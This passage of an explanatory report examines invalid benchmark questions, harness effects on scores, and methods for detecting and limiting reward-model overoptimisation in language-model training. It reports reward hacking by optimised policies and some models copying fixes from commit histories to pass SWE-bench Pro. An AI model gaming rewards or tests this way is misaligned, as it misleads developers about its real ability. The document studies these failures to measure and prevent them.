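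Five per cent is a realistic estimate of the share of a benchmark's questions that are invalid. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that Koyejo and Truong found up to one in twenty benchmarks invalid, where "benchmark" apparently means a single test question. Audits of harder tests have found higher rates.

The largest effort examined SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 bug-fixing tasks had each already passed review by three experts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found that at least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or task descriptions.

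The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, and faulty tests are one cause of failure. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. If the tests for all 82 rejected every correct solution, a model that solved every task correctly could score at most about 84%. According to OpenAI, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Progress may have slowed partly because few sound tasks were left unsolved, though OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

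OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit, which estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable, partly because some tests require the exact class names the original programmers chose. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

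If every broken task rejected correct solutions, a model could legitimately score at most 70%. But the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By our arithmetic, a model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved all the others. It may have guessed the missing details, remembered or copied the original fix, or passed tests that were too lenient. The share of broken tasks therefore gives a range of scores in which nobody can tell what a higher score means, rather than a fixed ceiling.

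*From Small to Large* (2026) shows where the faults in a medical question set tend to be. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the official answers to questions from three groups, without knowing which group a question came from or how any model had answered it. A second reviewer, told to defend the official answer, then re-examined each objection.

| Questions | Number checked | Official answer judged faulty |
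|---|---|---|
| All twelve models answered correctly | 60 | 0 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All twelve models answered wrongly | 107 | 65 (61%) |

The 61% is close to OpenAI's 59.4%, and it suggests that faulty questions make up a growing share of the gap between a good score and a perfect one as models improve. Better models answer more of the sound questions correctly but still get the faulty ones wrong.

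The faulty questions had little effect on the ranking, however. Removing all 125 raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the order of the twelve models unchanged, except that it broke a tie between two of them. This fits Hardt's view that rankings are more durable than scores. The auditor was also a language model and may make the same mistakes as the models it was helping to assess, so some of the official answers it rejected may be right.

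Human experts have confirmed a similar pattern in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. Twelve models all gave the same unofficial answer on 69 of 5,406 questions. The official answer was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers and an earlier expert review could resolve. But checking only for unanimous disagreement misses many errors. The earlier review had found 85 errors in the 5,406 questions, and the twelve models all agreed on a different answer for only 34 of them.

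Correcting a benchmark can make the top of its range usable again, at least for a while. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. On the 43 problems in the corrected top tier, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September and then solved the one problem that no model had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections make a score that high meaningful, but the tier can no longer show which of two future models is better.

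### A score belongs to a model and its software

A language model takes a test through a *harness*, or scaffold, which is the program that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and passes its actions to the test. A published score usually appears under the model's name alone, but the harness can change the score by more than the gap between competing models' scores.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's analysis of how test setup affects benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and sampling settings.

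The company that hosts an open model can affect its score even more. Epoch found that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. The causes included truncated responses and settings that never reached the model. The low scores provide almost no information about the model's ability, though they may be a fair guide to the performance those providers' customers will get.

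The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out by acting in them. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the text it can take into account at once).

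OpenAI described the benchmark as saturated. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models because the standard harness doesn't depend on the provider. Both scores can be accurate because they measure different things. The lower score is more useful for comparing how well models cope with the same tools. A customer whose product will include OpenAI's features may get results closer to the higher score. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's result on the standard harness would be a mistake, as would reading the 37-point difference as progress between two models.

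Using one harness for every model doesn't fully remove the problem, because a harness can suit some models better than others. Desai and colleagues saw this when they gave models no worked examples in the prompt, while HELM, an older evaluation project, had included some. Their rankings of three shared models agreed fairly well with HELM's on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74. The average was 0.25 on the four benchmarks they later excluded, which required models to write an answer matching a reference word for word. Three models give only a rough estimate, but the low figure suggests that those tests partly measured whether a model guessed the expected format.

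### From passing tests to accepted work

The comparisons so far set one test against another. Evidence of *criterion validity* instead shows whether a score predicts an outcome that people care about for its own sake. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) advises evaluators to decide first whether a claim is about such an outcome or about an abstract ability, because the two need different evidence. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, a statement on Bean and colleagues' review, gives the example that passing a medical exam is only a small part of what doctors do.

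For programming, a natural criterion is whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. In 2025, METR compared this criterion with automated test results for an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests in about 38% of cases, but none of it was ready to merge as it stood. Typical problems were missing tests and documentation, poor formatting and code that was hard to maintain. A test suite checks what a program does, so it can't detect most of these faults.

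Eighteen tasks and one early model are a small sample. In 2026, METR asked maintainers of three projects from SWE-bench Verified to review nearly 300 patches written by several generations of models. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. This estimate accounts for strict or inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers approved only about two thirds of the human patches that their projects had already accepted, and METR measured the models against that rate instead of 100%.

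Newer models passed the tests more often, and maintainers also accepted more of their patches, although acceptance seemed to rise more slowly. SWE-bench Verified was therefore a reasonable guide to whether models were improving at this kind of work, but it overstated how much of it they could do. Someone who read a score of 80% as "four out of five bugs fixed" would have overestimated the share of usable patches by about a factor of two.

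The gap doesn't measure a fixed limit on ability either. The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after review. Many of the faults METR found look easy to correct once someone points them out, and a harness that ran a formatting check or prompted for documentation might remove some without changing the model.

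## Estimating where the reliable range ends

Maintainers had to read the passing patches before METR could estimate how many were unusable. Developers would like to know sooner, ideally before an optimisation run begins, how far they can trust a proxy M. They can check the proxy's results against a more resource-intensive evaluation during the run, measure how far the outputs are from its training data, compare several proxies, or test its accuracy on a benchmark.

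### Checking against a costlier measure

The most direct method is to pause the run at intervals, measure something closer to the goal G, and stop once that measurement falls. For a chatbot, a developer might ask people to compare the current policy's answers with the starting policy's and record how often they prefer the current one's. With n comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.98/√n, so 400 comparisons give ±5 percentage points and 2,400 give ±2 (our arithmetic).

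Detecting a decline in win rate takes more comparisons, because the earlier win rate is also uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of size d at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about 3.9/d² comparisons at each of the two checkpoints.

| Fall in win rate | Comparisons needed at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |

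The size of the drop in gold score varies widely between training runs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training with rubric rewards, which score each answer against a list of written criteria. In a run on medical prompts, the gold score on a separate set of health questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. The final gap was 44 points, so the gold score ended near 28%, about three points below its peak. In a similar run on science prompts, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. If these scores had been human win rates, detecting the decline would have taken about 80 comparisons per checkpoint in the science run and about 4,400 in the medical run.

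Checking more often catches a fall sooner but also causes more false alarms. If the policy is holding steady and a developer runs 20 independent tests for a fall at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a fall. A stricter level makes false alarms less likely but needs more comparisons to detect a real fall.

For best-of-n, one batch of measurements can cover every n up to the size of the batch. An appendix to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* sets out the method. One samples N answers to a prompt, sorts them by proxy score and measures the goal for each. In a random subset of n answers, the answer ranked i-th from the bottom has the highest proxy score with probability

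C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting the goal values by these probabilities gives the expected goal under best-of-n. For N = 4 and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The estimate gets shakier as n approaches N, because it then rests on very few answers. At n = N/2, the top answer alone carries half the weight. Large batches are also expensive even when a model does the judging: generating 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them took about 700 GPU hours.

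A cheaper substitute is to hold back part of the preference data, train a second preference model on it and track both models' scores. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts an earlier experiment in which improvements on the training reward model stopped carrying over to a held-out one after about 150,000 training samples. But both models learn from the same kind of rater. If raters generally like a confident tone, both scores rise with it, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

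Whatever the measure, the result of a check applies only to the policy tested. Pan and colleagues' agents did well at one size and badly at a larger one, and nothing in the trend indicated that this would happen.

### Distance from the training data

Scientists in other fields also have to judge predictions that nobody can check. Chemists, for example, use statistical models to predict a molecule's properties, such as its toxicity, from its structure. They call the range of molecules over which a model is reliable its *applicability domain*, and they often judge whether a new molecule falls within it by how closely the molecule resembles those in the training data. They can measure this resemblance by the distance to several neighbouring training molecules or by the density of training molecules nearby.

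Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, turn this idea into an algorithm for environmental maps. Researchers often train a model on field samples from a few regions and then use it to map the whole world. One global map of soil nematodes, for instance, covers central Africa although none of its training samples came from there. Meyer and Pebesma define a model's *area of applicability* as the area where its average error matches its cross-validation error. (Cross-validation splits the training data into parts called folds, then repeatedly trains on all but one fold and tests on the remaining one.) The algorithm has five steps:

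1. Rescale each input variable, such as rainfall, to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data.
2. Multiply each variable by its importance to the trained model, so that irrelevant variables hardly count.
3. For each new point, find the distance to the nearest training point and divide it by the average distance between training points. This is the point's *dissimilarity index*.
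4. Compute the same index for every training point, using only training points from other folds as possible neighbours.
5. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the values from step 4. New points above it are outside the area of applicability.

In the illustration, the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 2.46/2.29, or 1.07. Step 4 leaves out a point's own fold because cross-validation does the same. The threshold therefore reflects how far from its training data cross-validation has tested the model.

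Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile by trying several thresholds in 972 simulations, where they knew the true value everywhere. In one case with 50 training points, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The dissimilarity index also correlated with the size of the true error (0.71).

The area of applicability depends on the error the user will accept. In a second example, the training points were in 50 tight clusters. Cross-validation with random folds gave an error of 0.021 and a small area, because most test points had near-identical neighbours in the training folds. Leaving out whole clusters gave an error of 0.039 and a much larger area. Both estimates were close to the true errors inside their areas, which were 0.024 and 0.043. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes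 software that also predicts the error at each point from its dissimilarity index, but only within the area of applicability.

A high index means that nobody has tested the model on anything similar, though the prediction may still be right. Meyer and Pebesma also warn that their simulated quantity was an exact function of the inputs, so missing data caused most of the error. When the inputs predict the outcome poorly, distance is a weaker guide to error.

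Text has no short list of input variables like rainfall, so researchers use other measures of distance for reward models. One is KL divergence from the reference policy, but that policy may not have written the answers in the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* sorts answers by whether the policy that did write them would plausibly have produced every token. In three training runs, the researchers paired each new answer with the initial model's answer to the same prompt and compared the reward model's preference with a gold model's. When the new answer contained tokens that failed this test, the two models agreed in 58%, 62% and 59% of pairs, markedly less often than when every token passed. This is still better than chance, so the reward model is less accurate outside its training range but not useless.

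*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) adds a second output to an existing reward model, Starling-RM-7B-alpha, to classify each input as inside or outside the model's domain. The researchers trained only this added layer, on synthetic examples, and it distinguished them accurately. A developer can then discard scores for inputs outside the domain. But recognising a medical question sent to a reward model for chat is easier than recognising a chat answer that exploits the model. An exploit may closely resemble the training data while a new and better answer differs greatly from it, in which case a limit based only on distance from that data would treat the better answer as riskier.

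### Disagreement among reward models

Another way to find unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. Models trained from different random starting points should score an answer similarly if the training data determine its score, but may differ if they don't. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation of the models' scores to flag answers unlike the training data.

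In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested two ways to build disagreement into the reward itself. With k reward models R₁ to R_k, the worst-case score is the lowest of them:

R(x, y) = min Rᵢ(x, y)

and the variance-penalised score is

R(x, y) = mean of Rᵢ(x, y) − λ · variance of Rᵢ(x, y)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies both rules, with λ = 0.5, to three answers with made-up scores.

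| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Poor, overrated by one model | 6.0, 1.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Poor, overrated by all | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Of the first two answers, the plain mean ranks the poor one higher, while both cautious scores rank the sound one higher. All three rank the last answer highest.

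Coste and colleagues used five reward models per ensemble, a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, they saw no overoptimisation under either cautious score. Selecting by the plain mean did lead to overoptimisation when they mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

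In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely affected the final gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered that reward. Disagreement also rose during training, as one would expect if the policy was moving towards answers whose quality couldn't be determined from the data. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty.

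The members of these ensembles started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Eisenstein and colleagues later found that ensembles held up better under optimisation when each member came from a separate pretraining run. Even these ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors.

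Suppose each model's error is s + eᵢ, where s is common to all the models and eᵢ is particular to one. The variance across models depends only on the eᵢ, so it contains no information about s. Averaging doesn't help with s either. If s accounts for a share ρ of each model's error variance, averaging k models leaves a share

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

of that variance (our derivation). With ρ = 0.5, five models remove 40% of it, and no number of models can remove more than 50%. A policy trained to avoid disagreement can still raise its reward through s, so the errors it learns to exploit are mostly those that the ensemble can't detect.

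*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also recounts a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving used disagreement between reward models to choose which answers people should label next. This worked no better than choosing at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward models' real errors. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to fine-tuning all the reward models from the same language model. The 2026 paper reports its own negative result from selecting by disagreement. Meyer and Pebesma had seen a similar problem in their maps, where the spread among their model's 500 decision trees didn't match the pattern of true errors. Far from the training data, the spread between trees can stay constant even as the predictions become highly unreliable.

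Results are better in simpler environments. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines ensemble disagreement with disagreement among human annotators, and reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents than nine other methods in tests on small decision problems and simulated robots. This figure may not carry over to language models, whose ensemble members usually share far more training.

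In a test with language models, distance from the training data and disagreement between reward models gave conflicting signals. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy with weak, medium and strong penalties for departing from the reference policy. They then optimised each version against three small reward models and measured its accuracy on school mathematics. The version trained with the strongest penalty gave answers closest to the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed most about those answers. It also had the highest cumulative reward hacking score, at 146, compared with 43 and 31 for the other two.

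This is only weak evidence that disagreement is the better warning, because three versions would fall into a perfect order by chance one time in six. The hacking score measures how far the proxy exceeded accuracy, with each measured relative to its starting value. It counts only the periods when the proxy was above accuracy, but for most of the training the proxy was below it, which is the opposite of hacking.

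An ensemble is one way to represent uncertainty about a reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes another, a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over rewards for each answer. This distribution can be turned into a single cautious reward that allows for the distribution itself being somewhat wrong. If the distribution is normal, the cautious reward is the mean minus a multiple of the variance (our derivation), the same form as the variance penalty. A single model can therefore provide the uncertainty estimate that an ensemble would, but it can also give a narrow distribution around a wrong score.

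### Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks

Developers choosing a published reward model usually look at its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer higher than three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The best model tested got 84.1%.

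They then checked whether these scores predict how useful a reward model is. For best-of-n, they drew 16 answers per prompt from one language model and let each of 113 reward models choose among them. Average performance on seven tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. Scores on an older benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), also tracked best-of-n improvements on mathematics and coding. However, best-of-16 is mild optimisation, which moves only about 1.8 nats from the reference policy.

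Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table groups the reward models by how well their base model and training prompts matched the policy's.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched (9) | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
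| Matched, but deliberately bad (3) | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different base model (3) | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Different training prompts (2) | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

(The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so one can compare results only within a column.)

A very low benchmark score predicted a bad result. Among the nine good matched models, benchmark scores varied by 19 points but had no visible relation to results after training. The correlation was about −0.3 (our arithmetic), which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The three reward models built on a different base model had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy in training. The pattern held in a second set of runs with a weaker KL penalty and on several other benchmarks. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers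 to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

They also reported each policy at its best checkpoint. The results therefore show how much a reward model can help if someone stops the run at the right moment, but not how soon that moment comes or how much damage follows if the run continues.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences, found weaker correlations. Its rank correlation with later performance was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.14 or less for the two other benchmarks it tested. All of these values are odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six models were ranked, and with six models even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

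### Why a more accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks answers. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO also depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability. If one reward model scores the better answer 1 point higher, the training signal is 0.25. If another scores it 0.01 points higher, the signal is 0.0025. Both models are perfectly accurate, but the second initially trains the policy 100 times more slowly.

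*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to a policy's answers. *Reward variance* is the variance of the scores that the reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. If V is the average reward variance at the start of training, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), so dividing V by eight doubles this lower bound. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't fully solve this, because a reward model can give almost equal scores to the answers the policy usually produces and widely spaced scores to answers it almost never produces.

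A reward model's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how fast a policy learns from it. Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but makes training fast because it scores one excellent answer much higher than the rest. The best reward model also depends on the policy. If only one answer gets a high score, training is fast for a policy that often gives that answer and slow for one that hardly ever does. Both results assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

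To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against six reward models, using a larger model as the true reward. Five were ordinary reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. They made the sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. They normalised all the scores to a common scale. The table shows three of the six models.

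| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. Over the first pass through the data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Much of the negative correlation comes from the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues included on purpose, and they don't claim that accuracy is generally harmful.

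These results concern speed more than the limit of the reliable range. In the first few passes, training on some of the ordinary reward models even beat training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence. Reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own were poor at raising the true reward and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer who wants to predict hacking should therefore measure accuracy on the policy's own answers, and measure it again as the policy changes. That requires new judgements from people or from a better scorer, which the benchmark was supposed to make unnecessary.

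### Errors outside the measured range

Suppose two possible goals agree on every measured output and differ on the rest. The proxy, the distances, the disagreement between reward models and the benchmark accuracy are then the same for both, so no calculation from them can show which goal is the real one. Each method therefore has to rely on an assumption about how errors extend beyond the data. Distance methods rely on errors growing with distance, and ensembles require the reward models' errors to differ. A benchmark score is informative only if errors on the benchmark's answers resemble errors on the optimised policy's answers. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs a bound on the angle between proxy and goal, Aouad and colleagues' KL budget requires normally distributed rewards, and a tail estimate depends on the tail keeping its shape.

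A statistical review also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same gap, noting that good predictions on one distribution of answers don't guarantee good behaviour on the distribution the optimised policy produces. It counts the question of when optimising a proxy remains safe among the field's most important open problems.

For best-of-n, a developer can limit the exploit rate without any such assumption, but only loosely. If people inspect 3,000 answers sampled without selection and find no serious exploits, they can be 95% confident that serious exploits make up less than 0.1% of such answers. In the worst case, where the proxy ranks every exploit above every other answer, best-of-64 could still return an exploit up to 6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 up to 63% (our arithmetic). Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit, because training can multiply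 an output's probability by far more than n.

Methods that don't measure the goal directly can still help decide where to measure it. Meyer and Pebesma recommend collecting new field samples where the dissimilarity index is high, and a developer could likewise ask people to judge the answers furthest from the reward model's training data. Gleave and Irving's result is a reason not to choose answers by disagreement between reward models alone. People should also judge the answers with the highest proxy scores, including those on which all the reward models agree, because an error that the models share does the most damage there.

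## Restricting the optimiser to the reliable range

Even good measurements of a proxy's reliability help only if the optimiser stays within the range where they hold. To keep it there, developers can limit which policies it may choose, how much it may raise the probability of any output, or how long it optimises the same proxy.

### Which policies the optimiser may choose

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy M and a goal G *hackable* over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise M while lowering G, and *unhackable* otherwise.

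In their example, a household robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, and the true goal awards one point per room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because a plan with a higher proxy score never cleans fewer rooms than one with a lower score. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen.

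In our extension of the example, the safe proxy stops being safe if the robot may choose at random whether to clean a room. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the goal. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 40% of the time, averages 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the goal. The rewards haven't changed, but the larger set of policies includes this pair, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

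Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If the set contains an *open* set, meaning some policy together with every small variation on it, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The geometry of Karwowski and colleagues, which treats policies as points and rewards as directions, shows why. If M and G are 10° apart, a small step at 85° to M, on the side away from G, is at 95° to G, so it raises M and lowers G. An open set always contains such a step.

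Restricting the search to policies that nearly maximise the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, because that set also contains an open set. Capping KL divergence from a reference policy that gives every output some probability doesn't avoid it either, for the same reason.

Over a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed plans, a safe proxy that isn't equivalent to the goal does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to this theorem the missing condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. A set of only two policies always fails this condition, and a proxy can only rank the two the same way as the goal, the opposite way, or as equal. The paper also finds that, for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, these conditions don't guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists, even for a finite set of policies.

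Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no optimiser would ever find it. For example, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Nobody can train a language model by choosing from a short list of policies, so practical methods aim for the weaker guarantee that the optimised policy is no worse than the one it started from.

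### The optimum under a KL penalty

The first section stated the optimum of the KL-penalised objective without proof. To derive it for a single prompt, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(M(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(M(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives M(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the training objective gives

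E[M] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so π* is the unique optimum.

The optimal policy multiplies the odds of an output by exp(1/β) for each extra point of proxy score, even when the output is no better. Suppose β is 0.1, one answer in 100,000 is an exploit that scores 1, and the rest score 0. The odds of the exploit rise about 22,000-fold, and it makes up 18% of the new policy's answers (our arithmetic). Heavy-tailed errors are worse, because no value of β prevents the failure.

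*Chi-squared divergence* penalises large increases in probability much more severely:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]²

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimum when β multiplies half of this quantity as π_ref(y) · max{0, (M(y) − λ)/β}, where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output's probability now grows linearly with its score. With the same β of 0.1, the exploit becomes only 11 times more common and makes up 0.011% of answers.

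Raising β to 0.42 would give a KL penalty the same 11-fold limit, but it would also hold back ordinary improvements. An uncommon answer scoring 0.2 would become 1.6 times more likely, compared with three times under the chi-squared penalty.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from the chi-squared penalty. They start from the idea that designers choose proxies that track the true goal under ordinary conditions, as average speed tracks good traffic in ordinary driving. They therefore define an *r-correlated proxy* as a reward whose correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

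For any policy that never does anything the base policy would never do, they prove that

(gain in G)/σ_G ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in M)/σ_M − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The gains are relative to the base policy. σ_G and σ_M are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy, and χ² is the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures.

The chi-squared term comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the proxy M equals r · G plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with G and has variance 1 − r². In the worst case, the new policy visits the states and actions with the highest remainders more often. The inequality limits the resulting rise in the average remainder to at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Subtracting that amount from the gain in M and dividing by r gives the bound.

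For the three answers from the first section, where the correlation between proxy and quality was 0.88, the bound is tight (our arithmetic).

| n in best-of-n | χ² | Lower bound on the change in quality | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | +0.078 | +0.101 |
| 16 | 3.9 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| 64 | 25 | −0.221 | −0.206 |

The training objective derived from the bound is to maximise E[M] − λ√χ², where λ = σ_M√(1 − r²). A better proxy needs a weaker penalty, so λ falls from 0.48σ_M at r = 0.88 to 0.14σ_M at r = 0.99. If the right-hand side of the bound is above zero after training, the true reward must have risen. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the right-hand side may never rise above zero, in which case the penalty only prevents harm.

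Developers have to estimate r by measuring the goal on a sample of the base policy's behaviour, and a sample can miss the outputs that matter. In the three-answer example, a sample of 100 answers has a 13% chance of missing C. The reviewer would then see only A and B, calculate a correlation of exactly 1, and conclude that no penalty was needed.

### Penalising outcomes as well as actions

The usual KL penalty compares how likely two policies are to take each action in a given state. Laidlaw and colleagues also replace this with a penalty that compares how often the policies reach each state and take each action there. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities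 alone can give a bound like theirs in general. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they will probably differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

The experiments used five environments. Three were simulators from Pan and colleagues' study of misspecified rewards. The fourth was a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The fifth was reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward. Occupancy measures have no simple formula in these environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and estimated the divergence from its output. The table gives the median true reward over five runs; higher is better.

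| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
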